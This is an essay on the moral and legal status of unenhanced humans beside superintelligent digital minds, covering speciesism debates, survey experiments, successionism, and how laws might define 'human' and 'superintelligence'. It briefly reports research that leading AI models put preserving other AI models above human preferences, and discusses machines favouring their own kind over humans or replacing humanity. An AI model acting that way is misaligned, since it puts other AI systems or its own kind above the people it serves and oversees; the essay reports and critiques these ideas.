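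Carter's argument easily passes the racism test because it rules out ranking one another's minds. A superintelligence might find it harder to follow, because it might see at a glance how well someone reasons. It could still refuse to act on what it knew, as a doctor can avoid using a neighbour's medical history in an argument about a fence. A more serious difficulty is that parents rightly assess how well a five-year-old reasons, and a superintelligence might think that humans need the same supervision as a young child.

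Ruth falls outside the circle. Rawls admitted that people who permanently lack the two capacities present a difficulty, and he didn't resolve it.

Some machines might also fall within the range. *Different Strokes* reports an argument by the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar that a system could have both capacities without having feelings, and would then be a person to whom others owed justice. They don't think today's systems qualify. For any that do, they propose a separate legal and political category, because existing citizenship doesn't suit beings that can copy themselves and merge. So the range view could deny machines a higher status than the townspeople but still give those that qualify a claim to share the valley.

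### Belonging to the human species

The simplest way to include Ruth is to say that being human is enough. Critics call this speciesism, a word that the philosopher Peter Singer popularised. *Science and Speciesism* explains that he defined it as a bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of other species.

Savulescu thinks species membership is as arbitrary as race, because it only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He asks people to imagine discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Presumably nobody would think the silicon half had lost their rights.

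Grau replies that people would still regard the silicon neighbours as human. The ethical idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. Grau cites two philosophers who show how much this idea matters in practice. Cora Diamond points out that people don't eat their dead, although the dead can't think or feel. Elizabeth Anderson observes that people think a child has a right to learn language but a chimpanzee doesn't, even if it is clever enough to learn.

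This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes the boundary less secure. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they share people's lives, a digital mind that had taught at the village school for forty years might count too.

Other philosophers, including Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon, base moral status on what is typical of a species. On this view, Ruth has full moral status because typical humans can reason, even though she can't. A superintelligence that valued reasoning could at least understand this argument. But it might reply that its own kind typically reasons far better than humans do, so the view needs a threshold above which such differences stop mattering.

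Suppose a being has full moral status only if typical members of its kind can reason. Agar's imagined sheep with the mental powers of a human would then lack full status, which seems odd, because typical sheep can't reason. The obvious fix is to let a being qualify through either its own abilities or those typical of its kind.

The repaired view judges Ruth by what other humans can do, but it uses the group only to raise an individual's status, so a capable person never counts for less because of the group she was born into. This distinguishes the view from racism, which it may resemble because racists also judge individuals by the supposed average of a group.

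### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to search for a property that makes humans worth protecting. In Grau's account, his essay "The Human Prejudice" relies on four claims:

- Nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans matter to humans.
- People already treat "it's a human being" as a reason, without needing a further property to back it up.
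- Philosophers who appeal to rationality or sentience instead can say only that these things matter to us, and so does being human.
- Loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea, like loyalty to a culture or an ethnic group.

Williams concluded that people may give humans special consideration simply for being human. That plainly includes Ruth.

Savulescu rejects the third claim because he thinks pain gives people a reason to relieve it whether or not they care. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, there could also be one to care about humanity. That's possible, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show that the reason to care about humanity exists.

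Comparing loyalty to humans with ethnic loyalty invites the objection that favouring humans is like racism. Williams thought that racists tend either to discriminate without admitting it or to invent excuses, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people who support human rights usually do so openly and without excuses. Savulescu replies that a racist could equally say "he's white" and give no further reason. Williams himself accepted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, a set of course notes, points out that even if humanism is a form of group loyalty, somebody still has to say which group loyalties are acceptable.

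Williams also noted that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will. This may help distinguish speciesism from racism in the case of animals, but it counts against the humans in the valley, because the digital minds upstream could argue their own case better than any of the townspeople could. If the digital minds asked for equal treatment and the townspeople answered only "you aren't human", the exchange would sound much like past ones in which oppressed people asked for equality and were told only that they belonged to the wrong group.

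Another limit of loyalty is that it can justify what humans do for one another, but not establish what anyone else owes them. A mother has a special reason to pay for her daughter's education that the man next door doesn't share. A superintelligence could likewise agree that the townspeople should stand by Ruth and still have no reason based on loyalty to help her itself.

#### Which side to take

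Williams tested his view on an imagined alien invasion. The aliens are wiser and better than people, and they conclude that the universe would improve if they painlessly removed human prejudices and some of human culture, or removed humans altogether. Williams suspected that anyone who relied on impartial values would have to collaborate with the aliens.

Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but said that if one did, people should reject their tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu thought people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that Savulescu's answer gives up on a moral justification for resisting, which is what Williams had asked for.

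But impartial values don't have to aim at producing the best universe. A Kantian could fight the aliens because they were killing persons or remaking their minds without consent, and she would defend the aliens if humans did the same to them. Williams's dilemma is a problem mainly for people who think that enough total benefit can justify anything. Williams's view does have one advantage over the Kantian's, because it clearly gives people a reason to defend Ruth.

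### The symmetry objection

If humans may favour humans because they are human, machines may presumably favour machines. And if people's greater abilities justify what they do to animals, a machine more able than people could justify doing the same to them.

One reply to the worry that digital minds would favour their own kind is that favouritism has limits. A father may rescue his son from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not steal that child's medicine for his son. So digital minds could be allowed to help each other first without being allowed to drive people from their land.

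This is right but incomplete, because the same permission is more useful to whoever has more power. If the digital minds owned the dam and nearly everything else, they could refuse to share and let the townspeople starve without stealing anything. Humans would be equally free to favour one another, but they would have very little to give.

Another reply is that machines might not be a "kind" in the sense Williams had in mind. The loyalty he describes grows out of a shared way of life, and two programs from rival companies may have less in common with each other than with the people whose writing they were trained on. However, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) cites research suggesting that leading AI models already put preserving other AI models above human preferences.

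The worry about ability is harder to answer for people who eat meat or support animal experiments. Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, offers a reply in *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), which imagines superior aliens called Gorgons. The group argues that humans have already thought of a "prime directive" against interfering with less developed civilisations, so more rational and moral aliens would surely think of it too. It concludes that a moral Gorgon civilisation wouldn't experiment on a moral species.

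The word "moral" is important in this reply because Speaking of Research is relying on a threshold that humans pass and laboratory animals don't. The reply is therefore only as good as the case for such a threshold. It also gives little evidence about whether the aliens would follow the rule. Human empires conquered people even though many of their own thinkers condemned conquest.

Someone could instead accept the comparison and treat animals better. A woman who opposes painful experiments on monkeys can consistently oppose a machine's experiments on her. She has to accept the consequences, which may include slower medical research.

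People who defend animal experiments by appealing to species instead of ability still face the symmetry objection, because a machine could appeal to its own kind. The most defensible position is probably the repaired view about species, which gives a being full protection if it can answer to reasons or if typical members of its kind can. A superintelligence could accept this rule without being loyal to humans. It might want to, because the rule would also protect a digital mind that lost its ability to reason through a fault but kept its feelings.

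### What people believe

Caviola and colleagues ran six experiments with a total of 2,217 American participants to test whether people put humans first because of their mental abilities or because of their species. In most of the experiments, participants had to choose which of two individuals to help. In one, they imagined that scientists had enhanced some chimpanzees to a human level of ability or beyond. In another, which used fictional extraterrestrials called Atlans, some participants read that typical Atlans were as mentally advanced as humans, and others read that they had only basic abilities.

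| Who needs help | Human first | No preference | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and less able chimpanzee | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Human and equally able chimpanzee | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Human and more able chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human and Atlan, typical Atlans advanced | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Human and Atlan, typical Atlans basic | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Human and monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |

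Species evidently matters to people, since most chose the human over an equally able chimpanzee. But ability matters too. When the chimpanzee was more able, the share who chose the human was no longer significantly above half, and almost three in ten chose the chimpanzee.

Participants treated Atlans much the same whether their species was usually advanced or usually basic, and the difference was not significant. So although Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon may be right about why Ruth matters, their theory doesn't seem to explain why most people think she does.

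Some of the results are worrying for people like Ruth. When participants chose between a human with basic mental abilities and an advanced member of an advanced alien species, their average answer was to toss a coin. Participants in the experiment with enhanced chimpanzees also chose between humans of different ability, including some with greater than normal human powers. About half favoured the more able human, and nearly all the rest had no preference. People's loyalty to humans may therefore do little to protect unenhanced humans from enhanced ones, because people would still regard the enhanced ones as human.

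Two of the experiments tested symmetry directly by changing the rescuer's species. In one, a human or a chimpanzee had to decide whether to feed trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. Of the participants who read about a human rescuer, 79 per cent said he should feed the humans, while 60 per cent of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said it should feed the chimpanzees.

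The other experiment used Atlans with abilities equal to humans'. In it, 56 per cent of participants said a human should save a human over an Atlan, while 40 per cent said an Atlan should save an Atlan over a human. Another 46 per cent thought the Atlan should toss a coin, and only 14 per cent thought it should save the human, so few people seem to believe that everyone in the universe ought to put humans first. Many accept that other species may favour their own, though they are somewhat readier to allow this for humans.

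People were also more reluctant to harm than to withhold help. In the last experiment, 63 per cent would save a human over an Atlan, but only 35 per cent would harm an Atlan to save a human. When the choice was between a human and a monkey, 82 per cent would save the human and 57 per cent would harm the monkey to do so. This fits the idea that loyalty has limits, although they are evidently looser when the victim is an animal.

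Children are less inclined than adults to put humans first. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave similar dilemmas to adults and to children aged five to nine, 622 people in total. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Adults may have partly learned their strong preference for humans, in which case a different upbringing might weaken it.

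None of these experiments involved digital minds, and people might feel less sympathy for software than for a chimpanzee. Surveys also cannot establish what is right. But most people's loyalty to humans seems to weaken as the other being becomes more capable, and any protection that depends on that loyalty would weaken with it.

### Should humans make way for successors?

Some people think humans should welcome replacement by AI, a view now often called successionism. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist in 2015 for objecting to a future run by digital minds.

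The main argument for successionism is impartial. If what matters is how much happiness, knowledge or goodness there is, and machines could have far more of it than humans, then a world of machines would be better. On this view, insisting on biological humans would be as arbitrary as insisting on left-handed ones. Savulescu, discussing Williams's aliens, wrote that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Successionists can add that humanity will change anyway, and that nobody mourns the fact that some of our ancestors' descendants evolved into us.

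In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

She does accept gradual change, like chimps evolving into humans, if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

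One reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that a preference isn't justified just because evolution produced it. But after thinking carefully, most people still want to love their families and don't want to hurt their opponents.

Another reader warned that most people might decide, after reflection, that deliberately having an unenhanced child is a form of child abuse, because the child would probably suffer more and live a worse life than necessary. If they banned it, unenhanced humans would die out without any violence, even though everyone alive had kept full moral status. Panickssery's preference for her own kind wouldn't do much to prevent this if she were outvoted.

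*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionism is likely to spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it hurts less to believe that humanity's replacement would be heroic or inevitable. This explanation may well be true, but it isn't evidence that successionism is wrong, and the belief that humans will always matter most is comforting too.

A better objection, which also applied to creating supra-persons, is that the value of new lives doesn't entitle anyone to sacrifice existing people. Successionists could answer that nobody has to die early if humans simply stop having children. But unless people freely chose this, someone would have to force them, and a government that sterilised its citizens to make room for better ones would be repeating a crime that governments have committed before.

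Even someone who cares only about the total amount of well-being should hesitate to let AI successors replace humans. If the successors turned out to feel nothing, the world would be left with no well-being and nobody to correct the mistake. And a reason to create superior lives isn't automatically a reason to end human ones, since both could exist together. A strict utilitarian would still eventually want to give the humans' share of resources to the successors, which is a reason both to doubt strict utilitarianism and to worry about AI systems that act on it.

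### What superintelligent machines would owe humans

In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what humans would owe superintelligent machines and what the machines would owe humans. Hume and Kant, two of the philosophers they draw on, give very different grounds for hope.

Hume thought people can use reason to get what they want but can't decide what to want by reason alone. If he was right, a machine could reason perfectly and care nothing for humans. Kant thought that acting immorally is a failure of reason, so a better reasoner might also behave better. Livingston and Risse describe one version of Kant's test for whether an act is moral, which rules out acts that couldn't work if everyone did them. For example, if everyone reserved the right to lie, nobody could communicate.

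This test may not save the dam. Suppose a machine adopts the rule that the strong may take what they need from the weak. The rule would still work if everyone followed it, and a machine that expected always to be the strongest would not expect the rule to harm it. To see what is wrong with the rule, the machine would have to imagine being weak, or already accept that the townspeople have dignity.

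Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might have a practical reason to treat humans well. It could expect something even more intelligent to replace it one day, and hope that its successor would treat it the same way. He calls this "recurprocity", one of eight principles he thinks sentient superintelligent machines might hold. He says that no empirical evidence supports these principles and that his confidence ratings for them are subjective.

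He has high confidence in recurprocity, but it gives a machine a reason to be kind only if the machine expects a successor it can't control and thinks its example will influence that successor. A machine that planned to stay in charge forever would have no such reason.

Van Belle is less hopeful about gratitude, and has low confidence that machines would feel any special obligation to humans for having created them. He also has low confidence that greater sentience brings greater goodness, partly because power corrupts. He is highly confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of less sentient species, which restates the symmetry objection as a prediction. He thinks machines might vary more in their morals than humans do, so some might be kinder than any person and others crueller.

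The other three principles would favour humans more. Machines that were unsure how much a being could feel might protect it to be safe, as British law now protects lobsters and octopuses. This would protect Ruth, who can feel as well as anyone. But it might not protect her from much more than suffering, just as British law still allows people to eat lobsters.

Van Belle also expects machines to draw fine distinctions between individuals, and so not to blame all humans for what some have done. That seems fairer than collective punishment, but it could make someone's protection depend on how well they had behaved. People usually think it would be wrong to use even a murderer in a lethal experiment.

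Finally, machines might preserve humans because people have something that machines can't reproduce, such as the experience of living in a body, falling in love or enjoying a meal. Van Belle compares preserving humans for this reason to insurance against losing qualities that might later prove valuable. But this insurance protects the species, not every person. A few thousand healthy people might be enough, and Ruth would not have to be one of them.

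## What "human" and "unenhanced" would have to mean

Ruth is clearly human, but other residents of the valley might be harder to classify. Suppose the town bans killing, moving or experimenting on any human for the benefit of a digital mind. One farmer has a degenerative disease, and surgeons have replaced most of his brain with electronics that do the same job. If the digital minds upstream argue that he is now a machine, a judge will have to decide what "human" means in the law.

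A definition can fail by leaving out someone who needs protection or by covering too many beings. The harm from covering too many depends on what the law provides. If a ban on lethal experiments also covered a few doubtful cases, the townspeople would lose little. But if every human could claim a vote and an equal share of the dam's electricity, each extra claimant would leave less for the rest. A company would then have a good reason to wire a few human neurons into each of its servers if that made them legally human.

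The definition doesn't have to match whatever makes humans matter morally. Most countries let people vote at eighteen, although people mature gradually. The line has to be clear and hard to manipulate, and it shouldn't have terrible consequences for the people near it.

### Four boundaries and seven cases

Lawmakers could define a human in at least four ways:

- by species, as a living organism that belongs to *Homo sapiens*
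- by descent, as anyone with human parents
- by capacities, as any being that can act on reasons and answer for what it does
- by body, as anyone born alive who has a living human body

The table applies each definition to the same cases. It assumes that the adults could reason normally before anyone altered them.

| Case | Species | Descent | Capacities | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated person | Human | Human | Human | Human |
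| User of a brain implant | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Child from an edited embryo | Human, unless the edits are vast | Human | Not until old enough | Human |
| Human-animal chimera | Unclear | Depends whose embryo it was | Depends on its mind | Depends on its body |
| Person with most of the brain replaced | Human | Human | Human if the replacement works | Human |
| Uploaded mind | Not human | Not human, unless copying counts as descent | Human if it still reasons | Not human |
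| Embryo | Human | Human | Not human | Not human |

The species test has to refer to whole organisms, because a blood sample also contains human DNA. Scientists can grow small clumps of brain tissue, called organoids, from human cells, and have got human neurons on silicon chips to play simple video games. According to *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, the law currently treats such organoids as property, like other material from human bodies.

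Gene editing raises a different problem for the species test. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Any two people's DNA differs at millions of points, so a few edits can't plausibly have made the twins another species. But nobody can say how many edits would. Biologists often treat populations as separate species if they can't interbreed. If centuries of editing left some families unable to have children with unmodified people, those families might lose their protection because of their ancestors' choices.

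The descent test avoids this, since edited children have human parents however many edits they carry. But it has no starting point, because everyone's family tree leads back to ancestors who weren't human. Lawmakers could fix that by counting as human everyone alive on a certain date and all their descendants. A harder case is a girl grown in a laboratory from DNA assembled using a database. Her body would be like any other child's, but she would have no parents, so the test would exclude her.

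A definition based on capacities, such as the ability to answer for one's actions, would protect an uploaded mind, and the farmer for as long as his new brain worked. However, it would exclude newborn babies and Ruth. It would also include any digital mind with those capacities, so the town's law would protect the minds upstream as "humans". Perhaps they should have the same rights as humans, but then the law should grant those rights explicitly instead of broadening the meaning of "human". A definition that required only the ability to feel pain would include Ruth and the babies, but it would also include the valley's pigs.

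The body test is closest to how people recognise one another. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) describes law professor Jessica Berg's version, in which a natural person must be biologically human and born alive. The requirement of live birth excludes embryos. The body test also works for the easier cases of chimeras, which are organisms with cells from more than one source. *The Global Person* (Cripps, 2018) discusses pig-human embryos that scientists have engineered as possible sources of organs. A pig with a human pancreas still has a pig's body, and a woman with a transplanted pig kidney still has a human body. But the test would exclude a chimera with a pig's body and a largely human brain, even though this is the case where there is most reason to worry about how people would treat it.

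The body test gives questionable results when a brain and body are separated. If surgeons moved a woman's living brain into a robot, she would presumably survive, but she might not count as human under the test because most of her human body would be gone. If a company grew a human body without a brain and installed a superintelligent AI in the skull, the AI might count as human.

The farmer passes the body test, but partly for the wrong reason. He should keep his protection if his electronics preserve his memories and character, but he would also pass if the manufacturer had installed somebody else's memories and character.

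An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Suppose a farmer dies, a laboratory scans his brain, and the resulting software remembers his childhood and claims his house. Even if the upload has the same moral status he had, anyone with the file could make a thousand more. If each copy were legally human, with a vote, the copies could outvote the other residents of his town.

### How law draws the line now

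Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, states that "all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights". The Declaration doesn't define "human being". Its drafters were responding to governments that had murdered and enslaved people whom anyone could recognise as human, so a definition would have added little. Article 1 also describes human beings as endowed with reason and conscience. If that were a condition, Ruth might fail it, but Article 2 grants the Declaration's rights to "everyone", without distinctions such as birth or other status.

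The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1990s treaty on biology and medicine, requires states to protect the dignity and identity of "all human beings" and to guarantee "everyone" respect for their integrity and other rights (Article 1). According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), member states couldn't agree unanimously on a definition of "everyone", so they left it to national law.

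The Convention doesn't define "human being" either, but its explanatory report records a generally accepted principle that human dignity deserves respect from the beginning of life. So in some countries an embryo may have dignity under the Convention without being part of "everyone". A later protocol against cloning also left the scope of "human being" to national law. Its explanatory report is much more exact about genetic identity, which it defines as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus.

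*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) is also more precise about techniques than about people. It proposes a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" that would ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with intentional, inheritable genetic changes. The draft convention defines "embryo", "somatic cell" and "reproductive cell", but not "human" or "human species". This makes sense for a ban, because a court needs to know only what the clinic did.

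It helps less once a child exists. The preamble warns that genetic science might produce a new human species or subspecies, and that others would treat its members unequally or deprive them of their human rights. Annas and colleagues call these beings "persons", which suggests that they should have rights. But Annas and colleagues also consider membership of the human species central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights. If editing did create a new species, that principle would give its members less protection than the preamble seems intended to give them.

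Some American legislators have run into the same difficulty when trying to exclude other things from personhood. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022) would have denied personhood to "animals". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the bill's sponsor soon introduced a new version that specified "nonhuman animals", apparently because she had realised that humans are animals too. She also added a sentence to protect corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The resulting law, the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) section of the state code, does not define "human", although its scope depends on that word.

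The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. It bars courts and other governmental entities from recognising the personhood of an AI, a nonhuman animal or "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". A domain is the broadest grouping of living things, and humans share theirs with fungi. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* has similar wording but refers to a "taxonomic species".

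The legislators were thinking about lakes, zoo animals and software, but their wording could also apply to people's descendants. If biologists ever classified a heavily gene-edited family as a new species, no court in Utah could recognise its members as legal persons.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced in the 2025–26 session, is more troubling for the farmer. The bill defines a "person" as a natural person or an entity that state law recognises as having legal personhood, but excludes AI systems. It doesn't define "natural person", but its definition of "AI" covers "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computation. The farmer's artificial brain fits that description. He and his opponents would therefore disagree about whether he is a natural person who contains an AI system or an AI system in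 a farmer's body.

The bill would also assign any assets associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so if the farmer wrote a novel, the manufacturer might claim the royalties. An upload would have an even weaker case, because it would be entirely software.

The same legislatures may treat embryos differently. Kalantry reports that Idaho's abortion law defines an unborn child as an individual organism of the species *Homo sapiens* from fertilisation, and that Utah's homicide law covers unborn children at any stage of development. She concludes from the legislative record and her own enquiries that legislators in both states use genetics to decide who is a person. She objects that this can't explain why corporations are persons.

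Her objection counts against the claim that only humans can be legal persons, but not against a rule that all humans must be protected. Such a rule can cover every human while other laws recognise companies as legal persons for other purposes.

*Re-defining the human embryo* proposes defining a human embryo as cells with an inherent capacity to develop into a human being. This definition helps to separate embryos from laboratory models of them, but a judge applying it would still need to know what a human being is. The paper also leaves open whether a chimeric embryo would qualify.

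### Enhanced compared with what?

None of these laws and treaties sorts living people into the enhanced and the unenhanced. A law that did would need a baseline for comparing a person's abilities, such as the range found in the species, what she could do at the start of her life, or the current average. The same person would often be classified differently depending on the baseline.

| Person | Species range | Own start | Average of the day |
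|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a measles vaccination | Unenhanced | Enhanced | Unenhanced, where most people have one |
| Patient born unable to speak, who speaks through an implant | Unenhanced | Enhanced | Unenhanced |
| Healthy woman whose implant gives her a champion's memory | Unenhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| Adult edited as an embryo to have a better memory than any past human | Enhanced | Unenhanced | Unenhanced, if most people have the same edit |
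| Unmodified adult among enhanced people | Unenhanced | Unenhanced | Below average |

The species range seems the most natural baseline, but it is very wide. A person could have a memory champion's recall, an Olympic sprinter's speed and a great violinist's ear and still be within the range on every measure, though nobody has ever had all three. The range would also grow as people enhanced themselves, unless the law fixed it at a particular date.

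Measuring enhancement from a person's own starting point gives stranger results, because it counts ordinary medicine as enhancement but not changes made before the measurement. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes measuring each person's baseline from age two and making some enhancements before birth or in infancy, because small children have no settled identity or values for an enhancement to disrupt. But if a law used this baseline to decide who was unenhanced, it would protect a genius who had been genetically edited before age two and exclude a patient who had just learned to speak through medical treatment.

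What counts as average changes over time. If most people had memory implants, a woman with a slightly outdated model might count as unenhanced, and her unmodified brother might seem disabled.

#### How small steps add up

Agar accepts moderate enhancements, which take people's abilities to levels within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans, and rejects radical ones, which go far beyond it. Brennan argues that a series of moderate enhancements could lead to a radical one. Each generation would come to treat its improvements as normal and decide whether to make another modest change, so nobody would experience a sudden break with their earlier life.

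Small gains in each generation could add up to a very large change. If people live to 80 and each generation lives a tenth longer than its parents, the 27th generation after them will live to more than 1,000. Brennan gives a 1,000-year lifespan as a clear example of radical enhancement, yet that generation would live less than a century longer than its parents.

He compares the difficulty to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. People can recognise a heap without knowing exactly when it became one, and he thinks they can recognise radical enhancement in the same way. He suggests four signs of it:

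- an ability that is impossible for any unenhanced human
- a change, or a likely change, in moral status
- a significant change in physical or mental vulnerability
- an inability of enhanced and unenhanced people to relate to each other

Brennan doesn't claim that these signs are conclusive. For example, no unenhanced human could do a standing vertical jump of ten feet (the record is about 5.4 feet), but he doesn't think such a jump would be radical. Running at 100 miles an hour would be radical, though it would hardly give the runner a higher moral status.

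The signs help philosophers discuss examples, but they would make a poor legal test. A court deciding whether someone still had full protection could not easily start by asking whether her moral status had changed. And if protection depended on being able to relate to unenhanced people, a socially awkward man might lose it because others found him odd.

Brennan also admits that some groups might refuse every enhancement, as the Amish avoid much modern technology. These groups would eventually live among people who seemed radically enhanced to them, even if nobody else had noticed a sharp change. He answers that a society can't wait for everyone to agree before it adopts a technology, though it should decide democratically at each stage. That may be a fair way to set enhancement policy, but the people who refused would still need protection from the results.

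#### Mostly original

Another approach is to classify people by what they are made of instead of what they can do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil imagined a future category of "mostly original substrate humans", who still think with their natural carbon-based neurons (the "original substrate") and are not enhanced by neural implants.

This definition doesn't require measuring intelligence, but a woman with edited genes and a thousand-year lifespan could qualify, because all her neurons would be natural. It is also unclear how much original material counts as "mostly". If the law chose half, the farmer might lose his legal category during a routine operation.

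### Protecting everyone or only the unenhanced

A special rule for the unenhanced has some merit because they are the most likely to fall behind. A law for all humans might do little for them if enhanced humans took most of the jobs and offices. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues also suggest that the unenhanced can't rely on other humans to put them first.

Suppose the rule forbids driving an unenhanced human from her home. A woman with Parkinson's disease could calm her tremor with deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes in the brain. If the device counts as an enhancement, she has to choose between treating her tremor and keeping the rule's protection.

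An exemption for medical treatment would cover a device that only calms a tremor, but it would not clearly cover an implant that treats a disease and also sharpens its user's attention. The manufacturer could also improve the user's memory through a software update ten years later, and she might lose her protection overnight. Brennan notes that some people who receive deep brain stimulation already feel unlike themselves and wonder whether a new trait comes from them or the device. It would be cruel to add a legal dispute about the same question.

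Someone would also have to check who was unenhanced. People might have to hand over medical records, submit to brain scans or prove that nobody had edited their parents' embryos. Employers could use a register of unenhanced people to avoid hiring them, and neighbours might treat registration as official proof of inferiority. A child from an edited embryo would be denied the protection because of a decision she had no part in.

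The protected group would probably also shrink. Each voter who accepted an implant would lose a personal interest in keeping the rule. If the rule covered every human, enhanced people would have a personal reason to defend it, and some of them would be powerful allies.

A rule for all humans is much better than one for only unenhanced humans at protecting people against killing, forced removal and experiments. The case is less clear when the law divides something scarce. If humans as a group kept a fixed share of the world's resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the most enhanced humans might end up with nearly all of that share. The law could separately guarantee each person a minimum, or require that essential services work for people without implants. Neither measure needs an official class of unenhanced people, just as a town can build a ramp without certifying everyone who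 uses it.

### A wording that survives most of the cases

Knoppers and Greely (2019), in *Biotechnologies nibbling at the legal "human"*, describe how laws and declarations already forbid cloning and changes to inherited genes on grounds of human dignity or genetic integrity. They suggest adding the word "substantially" to the test for who counts as human. According to *Biomedical law experts suggest it's time to expand the legal term* (2019), a news report on their paper, lawyers for the gene-edited twins could argue that the girls were substantially human, and a court might use the same test for a robot with a human brain.

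This would let judges respond sensibly to cases nobody foresaw. Knoppers and Greely admit, in a passage that ScienceAlert quotes, that rules that use the word "substantially" "are never fully satisfying". A bigger worry is that the farmer might have to prove he is human again after every operation, perhaps against lawyers who think a thousand times faster than his own.

A firmer rule could combine descent and body, and add a guarantee that nobody loses protection later. For example:

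> A human being is anyone born alive who has a human parent or a living human body. Nobody stops being human because of a change to her body, brain or genes. Copies of a human's mind do not count as human under this rule.

The law would also declare that everyone alive when it took effect was human, to give the descent test a starting point.

Under this wording, vaccinated people, implant users and edited children are all human, however many edits the children have. The girl from the database qualifies because of her body. The farmer stays human whatever the surgeons replace, and so does the woman whose brain is now in a robot. A pig with a human pancreas doesn't qualify, but judges would have to decide about a chimera whose body was neither clearly human nor clearly animal. They might also have to decide whether an AI in a human body that had never had a brain was "anyone born alive".

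Embryos are outside the rule because they haven't been born. People who believe that a human being has full dignity from conception will find this unacceptable, and it conflicts with the definitions in Idaho's and Utah's laws on the unborn. Lawmakers could leave the matter to each country, as the Oviedo Convention does, but an embryo's protection would then depend on which country it was in.

The sentence about copies also gives similar minds different legal status. Suppose surgeons gradually replace the farmer's brain over ten years, until no living tissue remains. His twin brother dies in an accident, and a laboratory scans his brain and runs it on identical hardware. Both now think with the same kind of machine, and each remembers growing up in the valley, but the farmer is legally human and his brother's upload is not. The upload might have a strong claim to be a person, but it would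 have to make that claim under another law.

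## What "superintelligence" would have to mean

A law that protects humans from superintelligent machines has to define the machines as well as the humans. Suppose a town's residents win a law that no superintelligence may control the local dam. The company that owns the data centre upstream answers that its machines aren't superintelligent, because they are better than any human only at engineering and finance. A court would then have to decide whether such machines count as superintelligent under the law.

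Everyday usage won't help the court much. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the word generally means AI that surpasses even "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning. But President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. On his usage, the law would keep all AI away from the dam, including spam filters.

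### Definitions by ability

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

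No machine could meet Good's definition read literally, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing can far surpass perfect play. Good presumably wasn't thinking of such games, but excluding them means somebody has to decide which activities count.

An intelligence explosion also requires much less than Good's definition does. A machine that was very bad at poetry and diplomacy could start one if it designed machines well enough, so a law that took effect only when a machine met the definition might come too late.

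Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

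The townspeople would need a different defence against each kind. If the company's lawyer is a program no cleverer than their own lawyer but ten thousand times faster, it can do more than a year's thinking in each hour of the hearing. The judge could compensate by giving the slower side longer to reply. If the company uses a million ordinary programs, the judge could limit how many documents each side may file. Neither rule would help against a program that understood the case in a way no human could, because extra time or fewer documents wouldn't give a human that understanding.

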